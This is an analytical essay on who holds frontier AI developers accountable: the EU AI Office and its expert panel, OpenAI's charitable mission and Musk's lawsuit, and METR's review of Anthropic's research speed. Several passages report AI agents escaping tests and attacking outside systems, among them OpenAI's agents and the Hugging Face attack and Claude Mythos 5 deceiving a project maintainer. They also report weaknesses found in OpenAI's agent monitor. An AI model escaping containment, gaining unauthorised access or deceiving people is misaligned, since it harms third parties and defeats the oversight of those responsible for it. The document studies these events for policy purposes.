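The wording seems to support Scannell on escapes themselves, and the Commission on risk assessment, at least for models that a company later sells in the EU. No court has decided either point. The requests for information are easier to defend than a fine would be, because the Commission may ask for whatever it needs to assess compliance, and both companies already sell other models in the EU. The security of those models may well depend on the same staff and test environments.

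OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the Act, Euractiv reported, although California had said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report. The notification doesn't mean OpenAI accepts the Commission's reading, since a cautious lawyer would advise reporting in either case. A needless report does little harm, while failing to report could bring a fine of 3% of turnover.

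### Forty officials and sixty advisers

About 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. In August, the Office wrote to almost as many companies as it has safety staff. The New York Times found in September that limits on staff and money had hampered enforcement and that the Office was still building its technical knowledge (summarized in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

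The Office can get outside help. Cornelißen reports that by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its evaluations.

Under Article 92 the Commission can hire independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance, divided mostly by type of danger: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and wider risks to society. The Office also held a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators need to be, and published the results as *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. It is easier to keep evaluators independent when the regulator pays them, because they don't have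 to worry about whether the developer will hire them again.

The largest source of expertise is the scientific panel, whose 60 members the Commission appointed in June (European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026)). They serve in a personal capacity for two-year terms that the Commission can renew. Most work at universities, and the rest at publicly linked bodies, independent research organisations or civil-society groups, according to the European Commission's page on the panel. The regulation that set up the panel (available on EUR-Lex) calls for public declarations of interest. This is an improvement on the collider's safety assessments, where Johnson had to work out for himself which assessors had ties to CERN.

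Under Article 90, the panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" without being asked if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk in the EU. An alert needs a simple majority and must give the relevant facts and reasons, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Office may then request information, evaluate the model and call for measures. An alert can also lead the Commission to classify a model as posing systemic risk, which triggers the duties in Article 55. If the panel lacks information, a third of its members (20 people) can authorise a request for it through one member.

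An alert doesn't oblige the Office to act, but the engineers who doubted Challenger's seals had no such formal route to an outside body with its own powers. The panel's members work outside the companies, so they should be less likely to have grown used to a flaw. But like NASA's launch reviewers, they depend heavily on what insiders show them.

On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI systems that improve themselves. Bot Mutiny reports that the experts warned Virkkunen that leading developers were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security, that many incidents might be going unreported, and that more capable models tended to drift further from what their designers intended. The panel then contributed questions to the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. This contribution is modest but useful, because a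 company can evade a vague question more easily than a precise one.

The Office will need this expertise most when it has to judge a claim of catastrophic risk. Asked about industry warnings that AI might wipe out humanity, Virkkunen told reporters that such statements could be part of the companies' marketing, and that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Both remarks are reasonable, but neither is an assessment of the risk. An official who dismissed the warning as advertising, or banned the product because of it, would be basing the decision on the company's statements rather than on an examination of the model, which Article 92 would allow.

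### The case for discretion, and who checks the supervisor

Peter Wills makes a general argument for regulators of this kind in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*. He defines supervision as a government giving its regulatory staff both the power to gather information and a good deal of freedom in deciding what to do with it. He argues that frontier AI developers warrant supervision because no other form of regulation can limit the dangers without losing the benefits.

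The alternative is to write rules and check whether companies follow them. Rules are predictable and treat everyone alike, but someone has to write them before knowing what will go wrong. According to the state, SB 53's list of reportable incidents did not cover the Hugging Face attack. Scannell makes a similar point about the AI Act, whose drafters he says "never envisaged" agents escaping from tests. He gives this as a reason why the Office has no power over such tests, but it is also a reason to give a regulator some discretion, since the rules will presumably not cover the next unexpected incident either.

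Suppose a rule required every dangerous test to have a human monitor. A company could assign one employee to watch 700 agents, and an inspector with a checklist would have to pass it. A supervisor could instead ask how many of last week's alerts the employee read. If the employee had read one in ten, the supervisor could tell the company to hire more people or run fewer agents, then check a month later whether it had. Bank supervisors work roughly this way. They read internal papers, question managers and press for changes before the bank has broken any rule.

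The AI Office has so far asked its questions mostly by letter, whereas bank examiners may spend months inside a large bank. The Act also limits the Office's discretion, so the Office can choose which questions to ask OpenAI but can't disregard the exemption for testing.

Wills recognises that discretion has drawbacks. Supervisors hold real power, sometimes with little accountability. They can be too harsh, and a company may give in to an unreasonable demand because it will have to deal with the same official for years. They can also be too soft. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve, about three times as many as similar banks. The supervisors had access to the bank and had found many of the problems, but they had not made it fix them in time.

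It is hard to tell whether the Office showed good judgement or softness in its August requests. It spared companies that were already talking to it, which saved everybody work but also meant that the developers with the best connections in Brussels could avoid a formal question backed by the threat of a fine. If OpenAI and Anthropic were among those companies, the October requests ended the arrangement. The Office is also part of the Commission, which wants European industry to compete. According to Uuk's summary of the New York Times, von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to regulate AI more strictly, because doing so might harm Europe if other countries did not follow.

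Wills would use supervision only where no other approach can achieve the goal, supervision can achieve it, and the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion. He doesn't claim that these conditions remove the risks. In the EU, companies can also take the Commission to court, the European Ombudsman can investigate complaints of maladministration, and members of the European Parliament can question Virkkunen. These checks work better against a supervisor that does too much than one that does too little. A company that receives an excessive fine will sue, but a citizen who thinks the Office let a company off lightly would struggle to get the case into court, much as Wagner did over the collider.

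The AI Office has most trouble with the last of Wills's three conditions. In November three civil-society groups, with supporters including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote to the EU's national leaders about this. They asked for the Commission to use all its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. According to Uuk, they also pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to develop the ability to verify details such as how much computing power a company used and how its models performed in tests. Until it can, the Office may often have to rely on a developer's own figures, as the German court relied on CERN's when judging the collider.

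## Who can enforce OpenAI's charitable mission

OpenAI promised to develop AI safely long before the EU or California had any law on the subject. Its founders, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, set it up as a nonprofit in December 2015. They agreed that its technology should benefit the public, that nobody should run the organization for private gain, and that safety should be "a first-class requirement". OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity.

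A charity has to keep to its purposes, whereas an ordinary company can usually drop a stated mission when it becomes inconvenient. But very few people have the right to sue a charity that strays from its purposes, and much of the fight over OpenAI's mission has been about who does.

### Who may sue over a charity's purposes

A private trust has named beneficiaries, such as someone's grandchildren, who can sue a trustee for misusing the money. A charity serves a large and indefinite public. If any member of that public could sue, the charity might spend its money on lawsuits, so American law traditionally leaves enforcement to the state attorney general. OpenAI answers to the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. In *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Delaware Department of Justice describes Attorney General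 Kathy Jennings, who is elected in a state of about a million people, as the representative of the charity's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity".

California has gradually let a few people besides the attorney general sue. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in Musk's case against OpenAI, traced the exceptions in January 2026 in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, published by FindLaw. In 1964 the state's supreme court ruled that people with a "special interest" in a charity, such as its trustees, could sue, partly because relying on the attorney general alone had practical problems. In 2005 an appeals court allowed a suit by a donor who had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles, and complained that the university had not appointed anyone qualified.

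A California statute contains a similar list, which includes a charity's directors and officers, anyone with a contractual or property interest in its assets, and anyone whom the attorney general authorises to sue. Customers, AI researchers and people whom a model might harm are not on it. Wagner lost his collider appeal partly because he had not shown a credible threat. But someone not on the list who sued to enforce OpenAI's mission would probably fail even with excellent evidence of danger, because the right to enforce it belongs to others.

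### The agreements of October 2025

OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and moved nearly all its staff and intellectual property there. In 2024 it proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, both investigated the proposal. In September 2025, after the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT, they told OpenAI's board that deploying AI safely was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce this, according to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025).

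The following month they agreed not to object to a revised plan. The business became a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the main safety commitments, and Jennings obtained very similar ones for Delaware.

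| Who must honour it | Commitment |
|---|---|
| The company's directors | On safety and security, consider only the mission and disregard shareholders' financial interests |
| The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee | Oversee how the company develops and releases models, with power to halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it |
| The committee's chair, Zico Kolter | Stay off the company's board, but with the right to attend its meetings and see its safety information |
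| The company | Give the nonprofit the staff, research and models it reasonably needs, free of charge |
| The company | Publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year |

OpenAI's directors must not consider profit when they make decisions about safety, whereas directors of a normal company who refused to consider it could expect trouble from shareholders. But most of OpenAI's directors sit on both the nonprofit's board and the company's, so the people who are supposed to supervise the company also run it. The agreements required that, within a year, a second director join Kolter in serving only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, seven weeks after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack. That makes two such directors out of 11, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the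 agreements' first year.

Bonta's rights of inspection are much stronger for corporate deals than for AI models. Senior people from the company must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of a committee of the nonprofit's board twice a year. He gets 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or the loss of its own power to appoint directors. He can hire experts to review such a transaction at the nonprofit's expense. The agreement gives him no such notice or paid experts when OpenAI wants to release a model, even one that might help somebody make a biological weapon.

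Bonta could still use his general powers over charities to demand documents and testimony. Disputes about the agreement go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The agreement sets no fines, so he would presumably ask the judge to order OpenAI to do what it promised.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that when the deal was announced, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never visibly imposed its values on the business. Kolter later gave some contrary evidence at Musk's trial, testifying that the safety committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had caused other delays by requesting more data. He said nobody had resisted. He did not publicly specify which models these were or what was wrong with them.

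The attack on Hugging Face is harder to reconcile with close supervision. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, reports that on 27 June OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to the cybersecurity test but advised that stopping it "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. Nobody has said publicly whether the safety committee knew. Its members are part-time, and the campaign found no sign that it had its own staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", although the nonprofit's safety committee can stop a release.

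Not For Private Gain therefore rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors consider only the mission. Its report is detailed but not neutral, since three of its five authors work for LASST, which sued OpenAI the same month. The events of June and July also don't show what the directors were thinking, because employees can run a test carelessly even if no director put profit first. Only the board's records could show whether any director did.

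### Musk's lawsuit

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He left its board in 2018 and later founded a competitor, xAI. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for betraying the charity. He also sued Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early investor, for helping them.

In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt the restructuring because it was "a toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She was inclined to block the plan if a trust existed, but Musk would have no standing to challenge it without one, according to Fortune (2025).

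OpenAI argued that a donor could not enforce a charitable trust. It relied partly on the 1959 edition of the Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of American law, which excluded donors from those who could sue. The January order relied on the 2012 edition, which includes them, and on the Californian cases. OpenAI also pointed out that Musk had given mostly through donor-advised funds. A sponsor such as Fidelity legally owns the money in these funds, and the donor takes an immediate tax deduction but can then only recommend where the money goes. Gonzalez Rogers answered that the sponsors had passed the money on as Musk advised. She reasoned that if donors lost standing by using an intermediary, a large share of charitable trusts would lose a potential enforcer.

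She left for trial the question of whether Musk had given his money on two conditions, that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and that its technology be open source. Neither condition is about safety. Open-sourcing a very capable model could even make the world more dangerous, because anyone could download it and remove its safeguards. A donor who wins such a case enforces the terms of a gift, which may not be what the public needs.

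The dangers of AI came up before the trial because Musk wanted to call the computer scientist Stuart Russell as an expert. According to Local News Matters, a lawyer objected that Russell had no scientific basis for putting the risk of a catastrophe at 1–3% a year over ten years, and that jurors might start to worry about their own families. Those figures imply a risk of roughly 10–26% over the decade. Gonzalez Rogers put off her decision. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reported that on 30 April 2026 she told the lawyers Russell could not discuss "extinction" or "catastrophe" scenarios.

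The judge did not keep AI's danger to humanity out of the trial entirely. SecurityWeek reports that Musk raised the prospect of superhuman AI killing everyone, and that Russell testified that the "winner take all" struggle over AI was a threat to humanity. But the judge warned the lawyers not to get "sidetracked". Her restriction seems right for this case. Whether a 2016 gift came with conditions doesn't depend on how likely human extinction is, and a frightened jury might have punished OpenAI for the wrong thing.

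On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the time limit was three years. Musk therefore needed to show that he could not reasonably have discovered the alleged wrong before August 2021. He said he had learned its true extent only in 2023. But Altman had sent him a draft announcement of the for-profit subsidiary in March 2019, and in September 2020 Musk had written publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

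The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises. They also did not reach the claim against Microsoft or OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself behaved badly by trying to hire away its employees, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. California gives its attorney general ten years to enforce a charitable trust, so a delay as long as Musk's would probably not have barred a suit by Bonta. Enforcement depends less on one person's timing when more people can sue.

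Musk complained that the judge had given "a free license to loot charities", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, which had rejected Wagner's case. By 26 May his lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second trial on competition law, according to *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026). The trial judge's view of California law does not bind other courts, and OpenAI can argue again on appeal that Musk had no right to sue. The appeal could therefore revive Musk's claims, but donors could also lose their standing.

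Although Musk lost, his suit made OpenAI disclose a good deal, including Kolter's account of the delayed models and Brockman's private notes from 2017, in which he wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk. Bonta had investigated OpenAI for a year and a half but did not make most of what he learned public.

### The coalition's petitions

People without standing can still ask the attorney general to act. In April 2025 more than 50 unions, foundations and civic groups petitioned Bonta to halt OpenAI's restructuring, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*. They wanted him to value the nonprofit's assets and make OpenAI transfer that amount to independent charities. They had a precedent from the 1990s, when nonprofit health insurers and hospitals became businesses and attorneys general made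 sure the charitable money went into new foundations.

The petition obliged Bonta to respond, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025), though he did not have to agree. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told him the groups had "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. The groups got part of what they wanted. The nonprofit kept control of the business and received a large stake in it, but the assets did not go to independent charities. The coalition, which now calls itself EyesOnOpenAI, says it was one of the driving forces behind OpenAI's retreat. That is plausible, though Jennings and Bonta were already investigating and Musk was already suing.

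On 6 May 2026, during Musk's trial, the coalition asked Bonta to revisit his agreement. The Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) lists among its grounds text messages between Altman and Microsoft executives that cast doubt on the board's independence. The coalition again asked for an independent valuation, and for a review of whether the nonprofit was really supervising the company. Three weeks later it wrote about a contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and another OpenAI director had invested. Lia Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* reports that the coalition wanted Bonta to find out whether OpenAI had withheld details from his office.

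Bonta agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had left out no facts material to his review, and he reserved all his rights. If OpenAI hid something important, he has grounds to reopen the deal. Neither letter appears to have persuaded him to do so, and a year later critics were still judging OpenAI against the original terms of the agreement. Bonta sued in November over the Hugging Face attack and named the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant, but he brought the case under consumer and nuisance law.

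The coalition has no obvious way to challenge his inaction in court, though it can publish more letters and its supporters can vote against him. Its requests were mostly about money and conflicts of interest, perhaps because charity law has well-established ways of dealing with both. Nobody has a comparable method for deciding whether a nonprofit has made AI safe enough for humanity.

### What a judge could enforce

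None of these disputes produced a court ruling on whether OpenAI was developing AI safely. Gonzalez Rogers kept most of that question out of the trial, the jurors decided whether the claims were filed in time, and Bonta and Jennings negotiated their agreements without a trial.

Even a lawsuit over the October agreements might not address how much risk OpenAI may take. The directors promised to consider only the mission, which restricts their reasons for taking a risk but not the size of the risk. If Bonta told the court in San Francisco that they had released a dangerous model to please investors, the judge could read their emails and minutes to see whether they had considered the share price. But if the directors sincerely believed that a quick release was best for humanity because a less careful competitor would otherwise get ahead, they would have kept their promise, however large the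 risk.

The rule does cover decisions that OpenAI's published policies leave out. In May 2026 the company issued a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Not For Private Gain calls it a weaker version of OpenAI's main safety framework, because it lacks the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of capability and mostly applies to models released outside the company. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the new framework, which gives OpenAI a reason to keep it narrow. Narrowing its charitable mission would be harder, because OpenAI would have to notify Bonta first.

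Bonta and Jennings have this power over OpenAI only because its founders started it as a charity. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation that no charity controls, and under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to make it balance profit against its public purpose. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary company, so an attorney general who wanted to hold it to a promise of safe AI would need a law other than charity law.

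## METR's review of Anthropic, and other experts who can judge but not punish

Attorneys general can take an AI company to court, but few of their staff could tell whether a model is dangerous. METR, a nonprofit evaluator in Berkeley, California, has that expertise. In 2026 Anthropic gave it extensive access to internal data so that it could judge how fast the company's models were improving. METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but it had no power to make Anthropic act on them.

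### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. A developer whose models help to build better models could get faster with every generation, which AI researchers call recursive self-improvement. Outsiders would then have less and less time to react. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) argues that oversight, if it happens at all, happens during the delay between an advance inside a company and its disclosure.

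METR's review lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal figures on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Some figures covered unreleased models, and METR also learned when most employees had got access to those models. Those dates are valuable because a model can help build its successor before the public knows about it.

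Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it had expected. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it checked Anthropic's records and questioned the people who produced them, but did not repeat the tests.

### What "twice as fast" means

METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores rose before and after October 2025. A ratio of two between the later and earlier rates means that Anthropic now makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two.

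| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Index scores, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index scores, other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index scores, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, partly from unpublished evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

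The confidence interval is less reassuring than it looks, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR got the wider range by changing its assumption about how difficulty varies among tasks. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, and not everyone on the team agreed with the overall judgement.

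METR offered two explanations for why the figure was lower when other developers were included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Access to the scores of unreleased models made it much harder to argue that the pace of progress had not changed apart from a single jump, when Anthropic released its Mythos model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who looked only at released models could see it that way.

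METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If so, without AI's help, Anthropic would have been progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

The interviews show why this is a guess. One researcher told METR that some experiments had previously not seemed worth a day or two of programming, but that people now tried far more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. In informal polls on the company's chat system, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR sensibly treated this as very loose evidence, since an employee who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run.

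Benchmarks also consist mostly of tasks with clear answers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, doubts how well the findings apply to more complex work. METR judged that AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers at Anthropic described early signs that it might soon.

### The missing evidence

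Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. METR reported that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". A table in the assessment lists what METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress (how much better the training methods had become) and details of forecasts and bottlenecks. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot check this finding themselves.

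Anthropic said it was redacting confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety framework, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to an Associated Press report that Brinsa cites. But he defended them for the same reason, and because the details had commercial value.

People who fear rapid AI progress ought to take this reason seriously, because publishing ways to speed up research would help everyone who wants to race. However, the same reason would justify cutting almost any information about the speed of progress, and it coincides with Anthropic's commercial interest. METR recorded the explanation without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

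Redactions weaken METR more than they would weaken a regulator. The EU's AI Office can act against a company based on documents the public never sees, but METR can only publish, so it loses some of its influence whenever Anthropic redacts part of a report.

METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. An auditor with a legal right to the figures could have insisted on seeing them.

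### Just under two

On the same day, METR published a second document, about what Anthropic had already told the public. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had read a private version in which Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate there was slightly below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

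The difference between 1.97 and 2 mattered because Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold at two, though the difference means nothing as a measurement. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and it must be plausible that AI is the cause. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had recently changed this threshold. Anthropic therefore writes the threshold, can amend it and decides when the company has reached it.

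The choice of baseline could determine whether the measured speedup reaches a factor of two. METR compared the recent pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been a relatively slow period for Anthropic. Measured against a faster earlier period, the same recent progress would be less than a twofold speedup.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But the two disagreed about whether those models had crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. METR thought it plausible that they already had.

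METR had been harsher about the previous risk report, from February, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In a May review, METR (2026) objected that a staff survey behind this claim had too few respondents, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It also published a second version of its review to reflect corrections it expected Anthropic to make, which suggests the company had accepted some of the criticism.

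According to Cotra, Anthropic disclosed in the week of METR's November reports that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The disclosure was in its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read METR's report alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company seemed to have crossed the line already. Anthropic's disclosure came in the same week as METR's report, but that doesn't establish that METR prompted it. Anthropic had the underlying data all along, and McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The company's lawyers also had reasons to favour candour, since investors can sue over a misleading S-1.

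On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). Nothing links these measures to METR's report either, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been calling for a slower pace since September.

### Was Anthropic accountable to METR?

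No law obliged Anthropic to give METR this account. Anthropic took on the obligation voluntarily, which Bovens allows, but it could also narrow the obligation along the way, as it did when it dropped the check on computing power. It could also decline to answer METR's questions. METR had sole control only over its own methods and conclusions.

A consequence is the hardest element of accountability to find in METR's review of Anthropic. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Can Say No?* that independent evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything. They distinguish answerability, which only requires an explanation, from accountability, where the explanation can lead to a correction or a sanction. Bovens is more lenient and would count bad publicity as a consequence. But it isn't clear that the publicity from this review was bad for Anthropic. The company was preparing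 to sell shares, and investors might be pleased to read that its models were improving twice as fast as before.

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest counting how many decisions changed after a challenge, rather than how many times somebody stopped a project. METR could probably count the corrections to the February report. Only people inside Anthropic know whether the company would have acted differently in November without METR.

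### Promises of permanent access

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Amodei's September proposal that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trained them. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately. Sam Altman then committed OpenAI to the same step, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues.

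Anthropic has started to keep its promise. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive such access. It was also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with several more, including Hugging Face. Two months is too short a time to show whether the access will be permanent.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has done the same. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors its AI agents, and found some. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. The access was temporary, and the exercise covered the system as it stood on or before 21 July, well before Altman's promise.

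Anthropic's terms for outside reviewers have improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an older arrangement that let the company veto publication entirely, though it made no redactions. For the November review, Anthropic could only redact, and it did so heavily. It probably redacted more because the November team had seen training data and forecasts that would be useful to a competitor, whereas Jurkovic and colleagues had seen only the internal risk report.

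There is a good practical case for giving outside evaluators permanent access, because an evaluator who has to negotiate access for each review will fall behind the developer. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long they take to build a system and how long outsiders take to check it. If Anthropic really is moving twice as fast as before, it made as much progress during METR's eleven-week assessment as it once made in 22 weeks.

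### Who evaluates the evaluators?

METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers, and it took no payment from Anthropic for this assessment. Anthropic did supply free tokens, the units used to measure model use, and METR used most of them to analyse data. Other developers have also given METR tokens and access. METR needs developers' permission to do this kind of work, and it acknowledges that it could lose access in future because it is willing to criticise redactions.

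The personal ties are closer than the financial ones. METR disclosed that one member of the November team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. METR also helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials say that the research community has always been small and that people from frontier labs are well suited to evaluate models.

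Gyges finds this inadequate. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and Gyges thinks the same rule would probably exclude METR. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff, and two and a half people is indeed a small team to review a company of Anthropic's size. Gyges further objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

Critics suspect that having friends and former colleagues at the companies might make METR lenient. Some of the critics Curi describes also object to its ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry that AI could wipe out humanity, and those ties might make it alarmist. METR's November findings don't fit either suspicion very well. It agreed that the risk from July's models was low, but it also told Anthropic that the company had understated its speed.

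Stricter rules on evaluators' independence would help, though they would shrink a small pool of experts. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Those criteria don't cover friendship, and the company still decides whom to admit. Most of the physicists who vouched for CERN's collider worked at CERN, so their ties to it were closer than those of METR's staff to Anthropic.

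### A tester that had to investigate its own test

A public body doesn't have to raise money or worry about being useful to a company, but it can have its own conflicts of interest. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models that developers voluntarily give it access to. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during one of the institute's tests and tried to deceive the project's maintainer. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, according to Bot Mutiny.

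The institute investigated the episode itself and was well placed to explain why the model misbehaved, because the test was its own. But whether the test should have let the model reach a real person is a question about the institute's own conduct, which someone else needs to judge. In principle, the institute answers to a minister, who answers to Parliament.

California's attorney general similarly complains that OpenAI removed safeguards and then failed to contain its agents. Company and government testers have the same reason to remove safeguards and the same duty to contain the model. Private evaluators can also be involved in such failures. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that it found three cases, later four, in which Claude models had reached the internet from a third party's test environment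 and got into real organisations' systems. Giving more outsiders access to powerful models will create more places where a test can go wrong.

### A panel without a laboratory

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess existing research for governments without telling them what to do. The panel doesn't test the developers' models, so it can't cause an accident like the British one. On 21 September it published its first thematic brief, on the attacks by OpenAI's agents.

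Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the panel found that no human had directed the agents' individual steps. Engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. This supports California's claim that OpenAI ignored or missed the signs, though it suggests much more strongly that OpenAI missed them.

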